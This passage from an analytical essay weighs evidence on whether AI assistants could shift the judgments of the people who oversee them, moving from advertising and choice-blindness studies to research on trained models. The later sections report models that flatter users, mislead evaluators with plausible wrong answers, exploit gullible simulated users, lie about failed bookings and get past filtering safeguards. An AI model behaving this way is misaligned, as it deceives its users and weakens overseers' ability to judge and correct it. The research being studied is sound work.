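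Their main measure was the *advertising elasticity*, the percentage change in present and future sales from a 1% increase in advertising. The median was 0.014 and the mean was 0.023. At the median, doubling a brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1%. Two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 7% were significantly negative.

A 1% price cut raised sales of a typical brand by about 1.6%, over a hundred times as much as 1% more advertising. But the price cut also costs far more, since the median brand spends only 2.8% of its sales revenue on advertising. A dollar given up through lower prices brings in about $1.60 of sales, while a dollar of extra advertising brings in roughly 50 cents, so cutting prices was around three times as effective.

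Most of this advertising lost money. Assuming a 30% profit margin, the median return on advertising in a given week was −88%, and only 12% of brands made a profit on it. About a third of brands profited from their full advertising schedule, compared with not advertising. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may overestimate advertising's effects, or may fear for their careers if they reveal that their campaigns don't work.

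Earlier estimates were higher. In experiments from the 1980s that randomly assigned households to different amounts of television advertising, the average elasticity for established products was 0.05. Reviews of published studies gave averages above 0.15, but Shapiro and colleagues suspect that researchers were more likely to publish large effects.

The study also gives evidence on how much of the demand created by advertising goes to rivals. Advertising by a brand's main competitor had a median effect on the brand's sales close to zero, but it significantly raised sales for about one brand in ten and lowered them for another one in ten. Apparently, some advertising brings new customers to the whole category and some takes them from competitors.

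These results are good evidence against the idea that companies can easily determine what people buy. They are weaker evidence about tastes, because a rise in sales could come from information, a changed taste or a false belief, and the researchers did not try to separate these. They also warn that their findings may not apply to new products. Because they adjusted for national sales in each month, their method would miss a slow change in taste that affected the whole country equally, which is probably what creating a new want would look like.

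### Listerine and bad breath

Listerine is a famous example of a company finding a want to suit its product. Joseph Lawrence developed it in 1879 as a surgical antiseptic. It went on sale to the public as a mouthwash in 1914, according to CBS News' *Almanac* (2016), but its big success came in the 1920s, when the Lambert Pharmacal Company began advertising it as a cure for "halitosis", or bad breath. The advertisements told of Edna, a charming woman who stayed single while her friends married, because nobody would tell her about her breath.

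*The Surprising History of Halitosis*, a page by the dental company Dental Depot, puts annual sales at a little over $100,000 in 1921 and more than $4 million by 1927. It cites no company accounts for this fortyfold increase. *History of Listerine* (2016), on the blog History of Business, reports that by 1929 the company spent over $5 million a year on advertising, almost as much as its profits. If those profits were what remained after advertising, sales must have passed $10 million, more than double the 1927 figure. The growth was clearly large, but the exact figures may not be reliable.

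The company's role is also open to dispute. An FOHBC history for bottle collectors credits Gerard Lambert, the founder's son, with inventing the word "halitosis" in 1921, while the business site Tweak Your Biz says the company found it in a medical journal from decades earlier. More importantly, other things were making Americans care about cleanliness. Gizmodo's *How Clean Was Sold to America* mentions better plumbing and public health campaigns based on germ theory. Some of the new demand might have appeared without the Edna ads.

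Lambert also failed to create other wants. It promoted Listerine as a toothpaste, a deodorant and a dandruff cure, but Smithsonian Magazine's *How Halitosis Became a Medical Condition With a “Cure”* reports that the public preferred it as a mouthwash. This supports Hayek, because a company with a famous brand, a large budget and good reason to sell more of the same liquid could not simply choose what people would want from it. We remember the halitosis campaign because it worked, so it tells us little about how often such campaigns succeed.

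Rivals followed, and the Lambert Pharmacal Company tried to keep the demand it had helped to create. It complained of "many imitations" in one Listerine advertisement and warned readers against "ordinary mouth washes" in another, which ran in the film magazine *Photoplay*.

It is hard to say whether the advertisements deceived these customers' judgment or shifted their standards. A man who bought Listerine in 1921 because he feared that his colleagues would avoid him may have been wrong. If the same advertisements then made his colleagues fussier about breath, his fear would have become justified, and he could learn every fact about the campaign and still sensibly buy the mouthwash. Similarly, an assistant used by a whole office could lead everyone to expect quick, confident reports, and an employee who insists on checking sources may then really be holding up her colleagues.

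### Which restraints would an AI agent escape?

Rivals restrain a seller by taking some of the demand it creates and by giving customers something to compare it with. In another essay in the same collection, Hayek argues that competition is largely a contest for reputation, through which people learn which grocer or doctor will serve them well. When a single assistant serves one user, it gets all the benefit of lowering her standards, and she may have no other assistant's work to compare with its own.

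Customers can also ignore sellers. *An Empirical Analysis of Complementarities Between the Consumption of Goods and Advertisements* points out that people can change channels, click away from online videos or throw out direct mail unread. A user can't so easily skip an assistant's influence, because it may be part of the answer she asked for. Influencing her can also take the assistant very little extra effort, since it is already talking to her, while a company has to buy airtime to reach its customers.

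Hayek counted on other people to protect a consumer who faces a single producer. They offer less protection to someone who consults an assistant in private. If her friends use the same assistant, their example may even reinforce its influence.

The small effects of television advertising are only mildly reassuring about AI agents. The companies in the study sent much the same message to millions of people, who also saw rivals' advertisements, and most of the companies seem to have misjudged the results. If an agent's training measured the effect of each attempt to shape its overseers' judgments, the agent would be less likely to keep making attempts that weren't worthwhile, but it would also get better at finding ones that worked.

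Overseers have some powers that shoppers lack. A developer can retrain an agent or change what it earns reward for, while a shopper who stops buying mouthwash can't rewrite the manufacturer's goals. Many users can also switch to a competing assistant, so an agent with no rivals is an extreme case.

Adding rivals won't always help, however, because a rival protects a user's standards only if it can win her approval by meeting them. Every mouthwash maker gains when people worry about their breath, and none has much reason to tell them their breath is fine. Similarly, two assistants that both find sourcing difficult would benefit if a user stopped asking for sources.

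## How easily human preferences and judgments can be moved

An agent can shape its overseer's judgments only if those judgments can change, and it runs less risk if she doesn't notice. Psychologists can test this more directly than sales figures allow. They can record a person's answer, alter the record, and see whether she notices and whether she answers differently later.

### Preferences formed on the spot

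Many psychologists think that people often have no ready-made preference to report and put one together when someone asks. A classic piece of evidence is the *preference reversal*, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe it as preferring A to B in a direct choice but giving B the higher number on a scale. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

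Suppose a woman is offered either a 90% chance of $10 or a 10% chance of $90. Each bet is worth $9 on average, and she takes the safer one. But when asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she says $8 for the safe bet and $12 for the long shot, which reverses her ranking. The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

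If she would also buy at those prices, a trader could exploit her. She starts with the long shot and gladly swaps it for the safe bet. She then sells the safe bet for $8 and buys the long shot back for $12, which leaves her where she started but $4 poorer.

An overseer might similarly prefer the answer with sources when she sees two answers about heat pumps side by side, but give the more confident one a higher mark when she scores each out of ten. Whoever chooses the rating format can then determine which answer wins without changing anything about her.

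Irrelevant numbers can also affect what people say they want. In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy products such as wine or a cordless keyboard at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits named higher prices, although students still offered more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. The digits acted as an *anchor*, a starting point that pulls later answers towards it.

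Later studies found weaker anchoring than this. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak anchoring with ordinary goods and lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the 2003 experiments, in which people named the payment they wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect. An assistant that asked "Was this worth at least nine out of ten?" before requesting a rating might get a higher one, but these results give little reason to expect a large increase.

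### The photograph swap

Preference reversals and anchors affect how people form an answer. *Choice blindness* is a failure to notice that someone has replaced an answer already given. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) introduced the term in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick:

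1. He held up two photographs, each with a copy of the other face hidden behind it, and the participant pointed to the face she found more attractive.
2. He laid the photographs down and slid the hidden card across to her, covering the one she had chosen with his sleeve.
3. She picked up the card, which showed the face she had rejected, and explained why she had chosen it.

Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including swaps they mentioned only in an interview afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike.

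Some participants gave reasons that fit only the photograph they were holding. One had chosen a blonde woman and then explained that he liked her dark hair. Others described the face they had originally chosen. One praised a woman's smile, though the woman in the photograph in front of him wasn't smiling. So at least some participants still had a trace of their original reasons while they defended the wrong face.

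Choosing between strangers' faces has no consequences, and few people have a considered view on it. The next experiments used questions that people argue about.

### Moral and political surveys

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park how much they agreed with 12 moral statements. Some participants rated general principles, and others rated current controversies, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime. When participants turned over the first page of the survey, a slip carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing opposite statements underneath. The ratings stayed in place, so a person who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to strongly agree that it should be allowed.

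The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers. Participants immediately noticed 34% of the reversals when the statements were general principles and 49% when they were about current issues. Most who noticed a reversal thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one of two reversed answers, and many argued coherently for the reversed position.

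People with stronger views on a statement were more likely to notice that their answer had been reversed, but they still missed about 31% of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely than others to notice.

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports similar results for political opinions. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, voters filled in a survey of 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. While each of 113 participants answered, the experimenter secretly prepared a second set of answers favouring the other side and then stuck it over the original. A control group of 47 kept their own answers. The 113 corrected only 22% of the altered answers that they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers,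 and 92% of them accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp.

### Do people come to prefer what they think they chose?

Failing to notice a swap doesn't by itself change what a person wants. She may briefly defend the wrong photograph, then choose the same face as before if she sees the pair again. Her later choices matter more than the missed swap for understanding how an agent could shape its overseers' judgments.

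*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) mentions several experiments in which people became more likely to choose an option after being told they had chosen it before. This effect may not last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reported a short-term change in preferences between faces that had disappeared a week later.

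In the Swedish election experiment, participants marked their voting intention on a 100 mm line before and after the survey. Those with altered answers moved an average of 16 mm towards the side that the false total favoured, compared with 2 mm towards their real total in the control group. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of participants with altered answers were open to switching coalitions. That count is generous because it includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, and 6% who began undecided and then picked a side. About 29% started with a preference and either lost it or switched. The researchers told participants about the altered answers at the end of the session, so they couldn't test whether the change would last.

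Strandberg and colleagues ran the same experiment twice, first with 140 participants, mostly young people recruited around a Swedish university, and then with 232. Participants rated 12 political statements on a tablet, which then displayed four of their answers for them to go over with the experimenter. The software had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale. Participants could correct any answer by pressing a button, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and once more after about a week. The researchers did not explain the alterations until then.

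After a few minutes, the altered answers had shifted 12 to 13 mm further toward the false report than the unaltered ones, on a 100 mm scale. After a week, the difference was about 5 mm in the first experiment and 7 mm in the second.

The paper emphasizes the larger effects among the false answers that participants accepted. A week later, 41% of these answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from where they began. But participants had been less confident about the answers they failed to correct, and less settled opinions may cross the midpoint more easily anyway. Counting all the altered answers, including the ones participants corrected, is safer. Combined this way, the published figures put about 26% of altered answers on the other side after a week in the first experiment, compared with 12% of unaltered answers, and 27% compared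 with 17% in the second. The false report therefore seems to have changed the side a person took in roughly one case in ten.

The claim that explaining an answer strengthens its effect needs the same caution. Half of the participants had to give reasons for their displayed answers, and the rest only had to confirm them. Giving reasons added about 10 mm to the immediate shift among accepted answers, but made no statistically significant difference across all altered answers. People who gave reasons also corrected somewhat more of their answers, so those who still accepted the false ones may already have been easier to persuade.

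Other political experiments have had mixed results. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made Americans see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily". *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, which used a similar method in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions.

None of this shows that people's standards shifted in the strict sense, which would require the change to survive full information. A Swedish voter might have kept the same rule throughout, to vote for the side that shares her views, but been deceived about those views by a false summary of them. Someone who rates a policy again a week later may partly be repeating what she remembers saying. To tell the difference, researchers would have to reveal the swap and then ask again, but in both experiments they revealed it only after the last rating.

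An assistant could attempt something similar without a trick clipboard. Suppose it keeps notes on its user's preferences and tells her, "You usually prefer quick answers over lists of sources." If that is false and she accepts it, she may explain why quick answers suit her and ask for them in future. The survey results make this plausible, but the effects after a week were small and came from one false report per issue. The experiments don't show whether repeating the report for months would strengthen the effect or give people more chances to notice the error.

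### Noticing without saying so

The main challenge to choice blindness is that participants may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen. In eight of 30 trials, the computer displayed the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain why they had chosen it.

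Participants objected to 56% of these swaps at the time. When the researchers later told them about the manipulation and asked which trials it had affected, participants identified more than four in five of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, and they rarely picked an unaltered trial by mistake. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they did not object to. Ten participants had never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

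This is strong evidence that people sometimes notice swaps they don't report. But swaps were easier to notice in this study than in the 2005 card trick, because there were more of them and participants saw each picture for five seconds before they had to speak. The evidence for hidden awareness was weaker when the researchers tested 23 new participants with black-and-white faces. These participants could later identify only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported, although their pupils had again widened.

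It's also hard to explain why political ratings were still different a week later if participants had noticed that the tablet displayed the wrong answer and said nothing. They would have had little reason to move towards that answer.

An overseer may accept an assistant's wrong description of her preferences because she doesn't notice the error, or because she notices but is too polite to object. The difference matters because in the second case her standards are intact and she can still apply them next time. The assistant's training data may look the same in both cases, because they record her approval but not her doubts.

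### People who rate AI answers

In the preprint *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online workers do the kind of comparison that developers use to train chatbots. Each worker read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better answer in each pair. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, described it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. The workers objected to only 18 of these 200 swaps, or 9%.

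One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then saw the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised that other answer as specific and accurate.

Only 21% of the justifications were as clear as this, drawing on the answer that the participant had rejected. In a larger share, 34.5%, participants described their original choice without objecting, and another 35.5% were too vague to match to either answer. Language models first sorted the justifications, and Wu then checked the results by hand. The page displayed only one answer, so participants had nothing to compare it with.

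Many of these participants may have had only weak preferences to begin with, since their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The experiment also did not test whether the swaps affected later choices. Still, the result suggests that asking raters to justify their verdicts is a weak check on whether the verdicts are really theirs. It does not show that 91% of ordinary ratings are wrong, because participants made their choices before the swap and normal rating systems don't replace people's choices.

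Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unreliable judgments in two existing datasets of ratings. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of raters therefore affects the results, but this isn't evidence that the inconsistent raters were easy to influence. Removing them may also have removed people with different values.

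Their paper separates several reasons why a rating might be unstable. A rater may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it. She may form a real but temporary preference from whatever she happens to notice. Or she may have a firm preference but understand the question differently from other raters, for example by taking "helpful" to mean comforting when they take it to mean informative. Consistency checks won't catch this last problem, because she will give the same answer every time. An agent could easily win over a rater who has no opinion, but this would hardly count as shaping her judgment, since she had no standard for the agent to change.

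### Experience, stakes and settled views

The opposing view is that these experiments test people when their judgments are least reliable, on unfamiliar questions with nothing at stake. The economist Charles Plott argued that choices may be erratic at first but settle into stable preferences as people practise and see the results. On this view, an overseer who works with an assistant every day and experiences the consequences of its advice should be much harder to influence than a student rating a photograph.

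In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another, would disappear when people played for real money. They found that the reversals persisted. In 1996, James Cox and Grether had people trade bets repeatedly in auctions, where they saw the results of their bids. Their prices came largely into line with their choices, which suggests that repeated practice with feedback helps even though real money alone wasn't enough.

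There is less evidence on whether higher stakes reduce choice blindness. Grassi and colleagues promised some participants a better chance of winning a voucher for each correct choice, and this didn't make them significantly more likely to report swaps. But the reward was for guessing which photograph had the higher rating in a competition, so participants lost nothing by not reporting a swap.

Many opinions are also stable when nobody interferes. In the week-long Swedish experiments, ratings of unaltered statements barely moved on average. Strandberg and colleagues cite research in which people's party loyalties hardly changed over almost four decades. In the election experiment, about half of the people who resisted the false total said they had ignored it because of their ideology or past votes. But the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many Americans gave nearly random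 answers when asked the same policy questions months apart. How stable a person's preferences are depends heavily on what they are about.

The Swedish participants' unaltered opinions held steady in the same week that some of their altered ones moved, so opinions that are stable when left alone can still be shifted by interference. But these experiments are far from showing that anyone can instil any value they like in an overseer. Participants corrected about half of the false political answers, and were most likely to correct opinions they held strongly and confidently. In the second experiment, those who scored higher on a short test of analytical thinking also corrected more, but those who were more involved in politics did not. Developers might therefore do better to choose overseers for careful reasoning than for enthusiasm about the subject.

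### Which overseers' judgments are fragile

An overseer's judgment is hard to sway when she knows the subject, can compare the answers directly and will find out later whether she was right. A programmer who runs an assistant's code soon learns whether it works, and she is unlikely to believe the assistant if it tells her that she doesn't mind crashes. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

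They are more doubtful about ratings of political neutrality, harmfulness, emotional support and controversial advice. Raters often meet these questions in unfamiliar forms, weigh several values at once and never learn whether they judged well. The user with the heat pump is somewhere in between. She will eventually see her heating bills, but she may have no settled view on how many sources an answer needs, and seeing the bills won't help her form one.

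Fragile judgments can also strongly affect training. In another part of *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu trained small reward models on a public dataset after reversing 30% of its labels. The models largely kept their ability to separate good answers from bad when the reversed labels were on the clearest pairs, but almost entirely lost it when they were on the closest pairs. This suggests that an agent could greatly affect what a reward model learns by influencing only its overseers' close calls, without changing their firmest opinions. Wu reversed the labels deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often people's judgments go wrong.

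## What trained AI systems have been found to do

Experiments show that people's judgments can be changed, but not that training leads AI systems to change them. Studies of trained systems are relevant to three separate claims. The first is that an assistant may flatter its users, which gives them more of what they already approve of. The second is that it may convince them that a wrong answer is right. The third is that it may shift their standards so that work that takes less effort satisfies them.

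The first claim has strong support, some of it from commercial chatbots. An experiment with real evaluators supports the second. The third has little support, mostly from simulated people and from trials in which researchers told a chatbot to be agreeable and then measured how its users changed.

### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users too much and agreed with them too readily. In early May, the company explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It said the user ratings had probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Small trials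 before the release had suggested that users liked the new version, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

The episode shows that training partly on users' approval can make a deployed assistant worse without the usual checks stopping it, but it doesn't show that the assistant changed anyone's standards. Users presumably liked agreement before the update, and the update gave them more of it. OpenAI had also changed several things at once, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the only cause.

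Other developers have run into the same problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving a chatbot in production, concludes that predicted thumbs-up are unsuitable as a direct training target. People tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, when exchanging thanks and good wishes, so the prediction favoured flattery, much as Meta's predicted hearts favoured affectionate goodbyes. They also tended to give a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it. A model trained on this signal would learn to ask fewer questions, even when asking would improve its answer. After a failed experiment, the developers kept the prediction only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

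Flattery is common across models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum readers had blamed the writer of every post, but the models, on average, said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

Many people prefer flattering answers from the start. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without telling them which was which. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one tended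 to say it gave the most objective advice.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that participants rated an objective assistant lower for respect and trust. It averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for a strongly flattering assistant, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for an ordinary assistant. The ordinary assistant's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the flattering ones. An assistant can therefore gain approval by flattering people without first changing their standards, so high ratings alone don't show that a flattering assistant has influenced its users.

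### Evaluators who approved of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training for approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

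For the reading task, the researchers trained two versions of the model, each with a different reward model. One reward model was fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had no large collection of human verdicts on programs, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this substitute because students in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests.

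The researchers then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval after training (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
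|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose even though the answers were correct barely more often. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions do not explain the difference.

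Before training, the model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. Its faulty programs also became harder to read and better at passing the tests evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program the model wrote before training.

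Wen and colleagues checked whether the evaluators had put in less effort. Those who judged the reading answers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

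All of this is evidence that the evaluators were deceived. They wanted correct answers throughout, and would presumably have rejected the wrong ones if they had known the facts. Training changed the material they were judging, although the paper describes training as weakening their ability to evaluate. Nobody tested whether they became worse at judging other work.

The models were small even for 2024, and the time limits were tight. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but it might also defend its remaining mistakes better. Detection may also be difficult. The researchers tried a method that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified a flaw planted by other researchers, but it did little better than guessing on the model they had trained themselves.

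### A model that learned which users to exploit

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. After each round of conversations, an algorithm made the assistant more likely to produce the kinds of reply that the simulated users had liked and less likely to produce the kinds they had disliked.

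| Setting | What the simulated user wants | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit or plan | To encourage it |
| Booking | A ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | To claim success, stall, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Help in deciding whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
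| Politics | An answer on a contested issue | To agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

When every user rewarded the harmful behaviour, it appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

The therapy and politics results show flattery, since the users already wanted agreement. A system that falsely claims to have booked a ticket misleads the user's judgment. The other two behaviours come closer to changing what a user wants.

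In the advice setting, users who took the harmful step had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The assistant therefore gained by changing what users did between ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. The set-up also changes users' experience but not necessarily their standards, because someone in a good mood may give more thumbs-up while still wanting the same things from an assistant.

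The booking assistant sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who gave up the trip would no longer have a failed booking to complain about. This is a small example of steering a person towards a wish that is easier to satisfy, though the exchange lasted two turns and the user was a language model.

#### Two users in every hundred

Real users of a therapy chatbot are unlikely to all reward bad advice, so the researchers made most users in this setting prefer responsible replies. They described these users in the background information as independent. They described the rest as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users still rewarded encouragement.

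Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving properly with the others. It did the same in another test in which the background information did not describe the exploitable users as gullible. An assistant that treated everyone alike would have lost approval from one group or the other, so training favoured telling the groups apart.

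A developer could easily miss this. If 2% of users are exploitable, someone who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none with those users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either, since the model's scores were no different from those before training.

#### Safety training and a second model as judge

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed existing safety data into every round of training, using it for up to 75% of the examples. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

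The researchers then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This filtering often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that got through.

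In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking at all, which the filter was worse at detecting. The safeguard against deception therefore made influencing what users wanted more attractive by comparison. This is a single case, but it gives a reason to check what replaces a behaviour that a filter has removed.

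The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always defended its harmful advice as good for the user, even when this required misreading the user's situation. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so its reasoning is weak evidence about whether the model intended to manipulate anyone.

These experiments provide the least evidence about slow changes in standards, because the conversations were only one or two turns long. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and produced no more harmful behaviour than before. They did not experiment on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems.

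### Recommenders that move simulated preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared two recommenders using simulated users. One tried to please users at each step, and the other planned for their engagement over a series of steps. A user's engagement with an item depended on how closely it matched her preferences. The researchers could therefore score the same recommendations by her preferences at the time, by her original preferences, or by those she would have developed if she had seen random recommendations.

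| Recommender | By users' preferences at the time | By their original preferences | By the preferences they would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, also rewarded on the other two scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender performed best when judged by the preferences users had at the time of each recommendation. It did this by shifting nearly all users toward the same small range of tastes, and its later recommendations were worth almost nothing when judged by their original preferences. A company that measured only current engagement would have chosen this recommender. The short-term recommender also changed users' preferences, but much less.

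The third recommender was rewarded for all three scores. It got somewhat less engagement but kept users much closer to their original tastes. To use this method on real people, a company would have to estimate preferences it can't observe. Carroll and colleagues found that the method still worked when they trained the recommender with a model of users learned from past choices, but those choices also came from simulated users.

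The result depends on three assumptions about the simulated users. They gradually adopt more "convenient" preferences, which they expect the recommender to serve better, an idea the researchers adapted from an economic theory. Users with particular tastes choose less randomly, which makes them easier to serve. All the users start with similar preferences. The researchers say they chose a set-up in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive.

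The political news recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained depends on a different assumption, that seeing articles from the other side makes partisan readers more partisan. They compared it with a crude rule that showed random articles for the first third of the series and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The crude rule earned a similar number of clicks. A developer could have avoided the polarising strategy with little loss of clicks, yet repeated training kept producing it. The trained recommender also used the same strategy on simulated readers it had not met in training, so it had learned more than a set of responses to particular users.

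Both simulations assume how easily preferences change and in which direction. Neither includes friends who object or users who get bored and leave.

### Trials with real users

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts its users' wishes towards its own goals while appearing to serve them. It presents this as a risk, not a measured effect. The closest measurements come from trials in which people talk to a chatbot and then answer questions about themselves.

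Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments on how flattering AI replies affect people's judgments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either supported them or sided with the readers. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who read the other reply. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

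The conversations changed how people judged their own conduct. This is closer to a deceived judgment than to a shifted standard, because someone can become surer that she behaved fairly without changing her idea of fairness. In the first experiment, the comparison reply took the opposite side, so part of the two-point gap may come from that reply persuading people that they were wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, which could reveal gradual shifts that a single conversation would be unlikely to show. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a control group used none. Participants preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the flattering chatbot were also less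 satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. Both effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The flattery had no detectable effect on participants' intellectual humility.

The researchers suggest that a chatbot which understands people without effort leads them to expect more of everyone else. If they are right, the standard that shifted is the one people apply to their friends, and the chatbot would gain only by comparison.

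It would be more worrying for an overseer if ratings rose while the work stayed the same, and the trial found slight evidence of this. The chatbots had fixed instructions and no memory of earlier conversations, yet participants felt more understood by the neutral and flattering chatbots as the weeks passed, and this rating rose faster for the flattering one. The other ratings, such as participants' mood after a conversation, stayed flat or fell slightly. Participants may also have become better at explaining their problems to a chatbot, which could account for some of the rise.

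People's choice of whom to confide in can change within minutes. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

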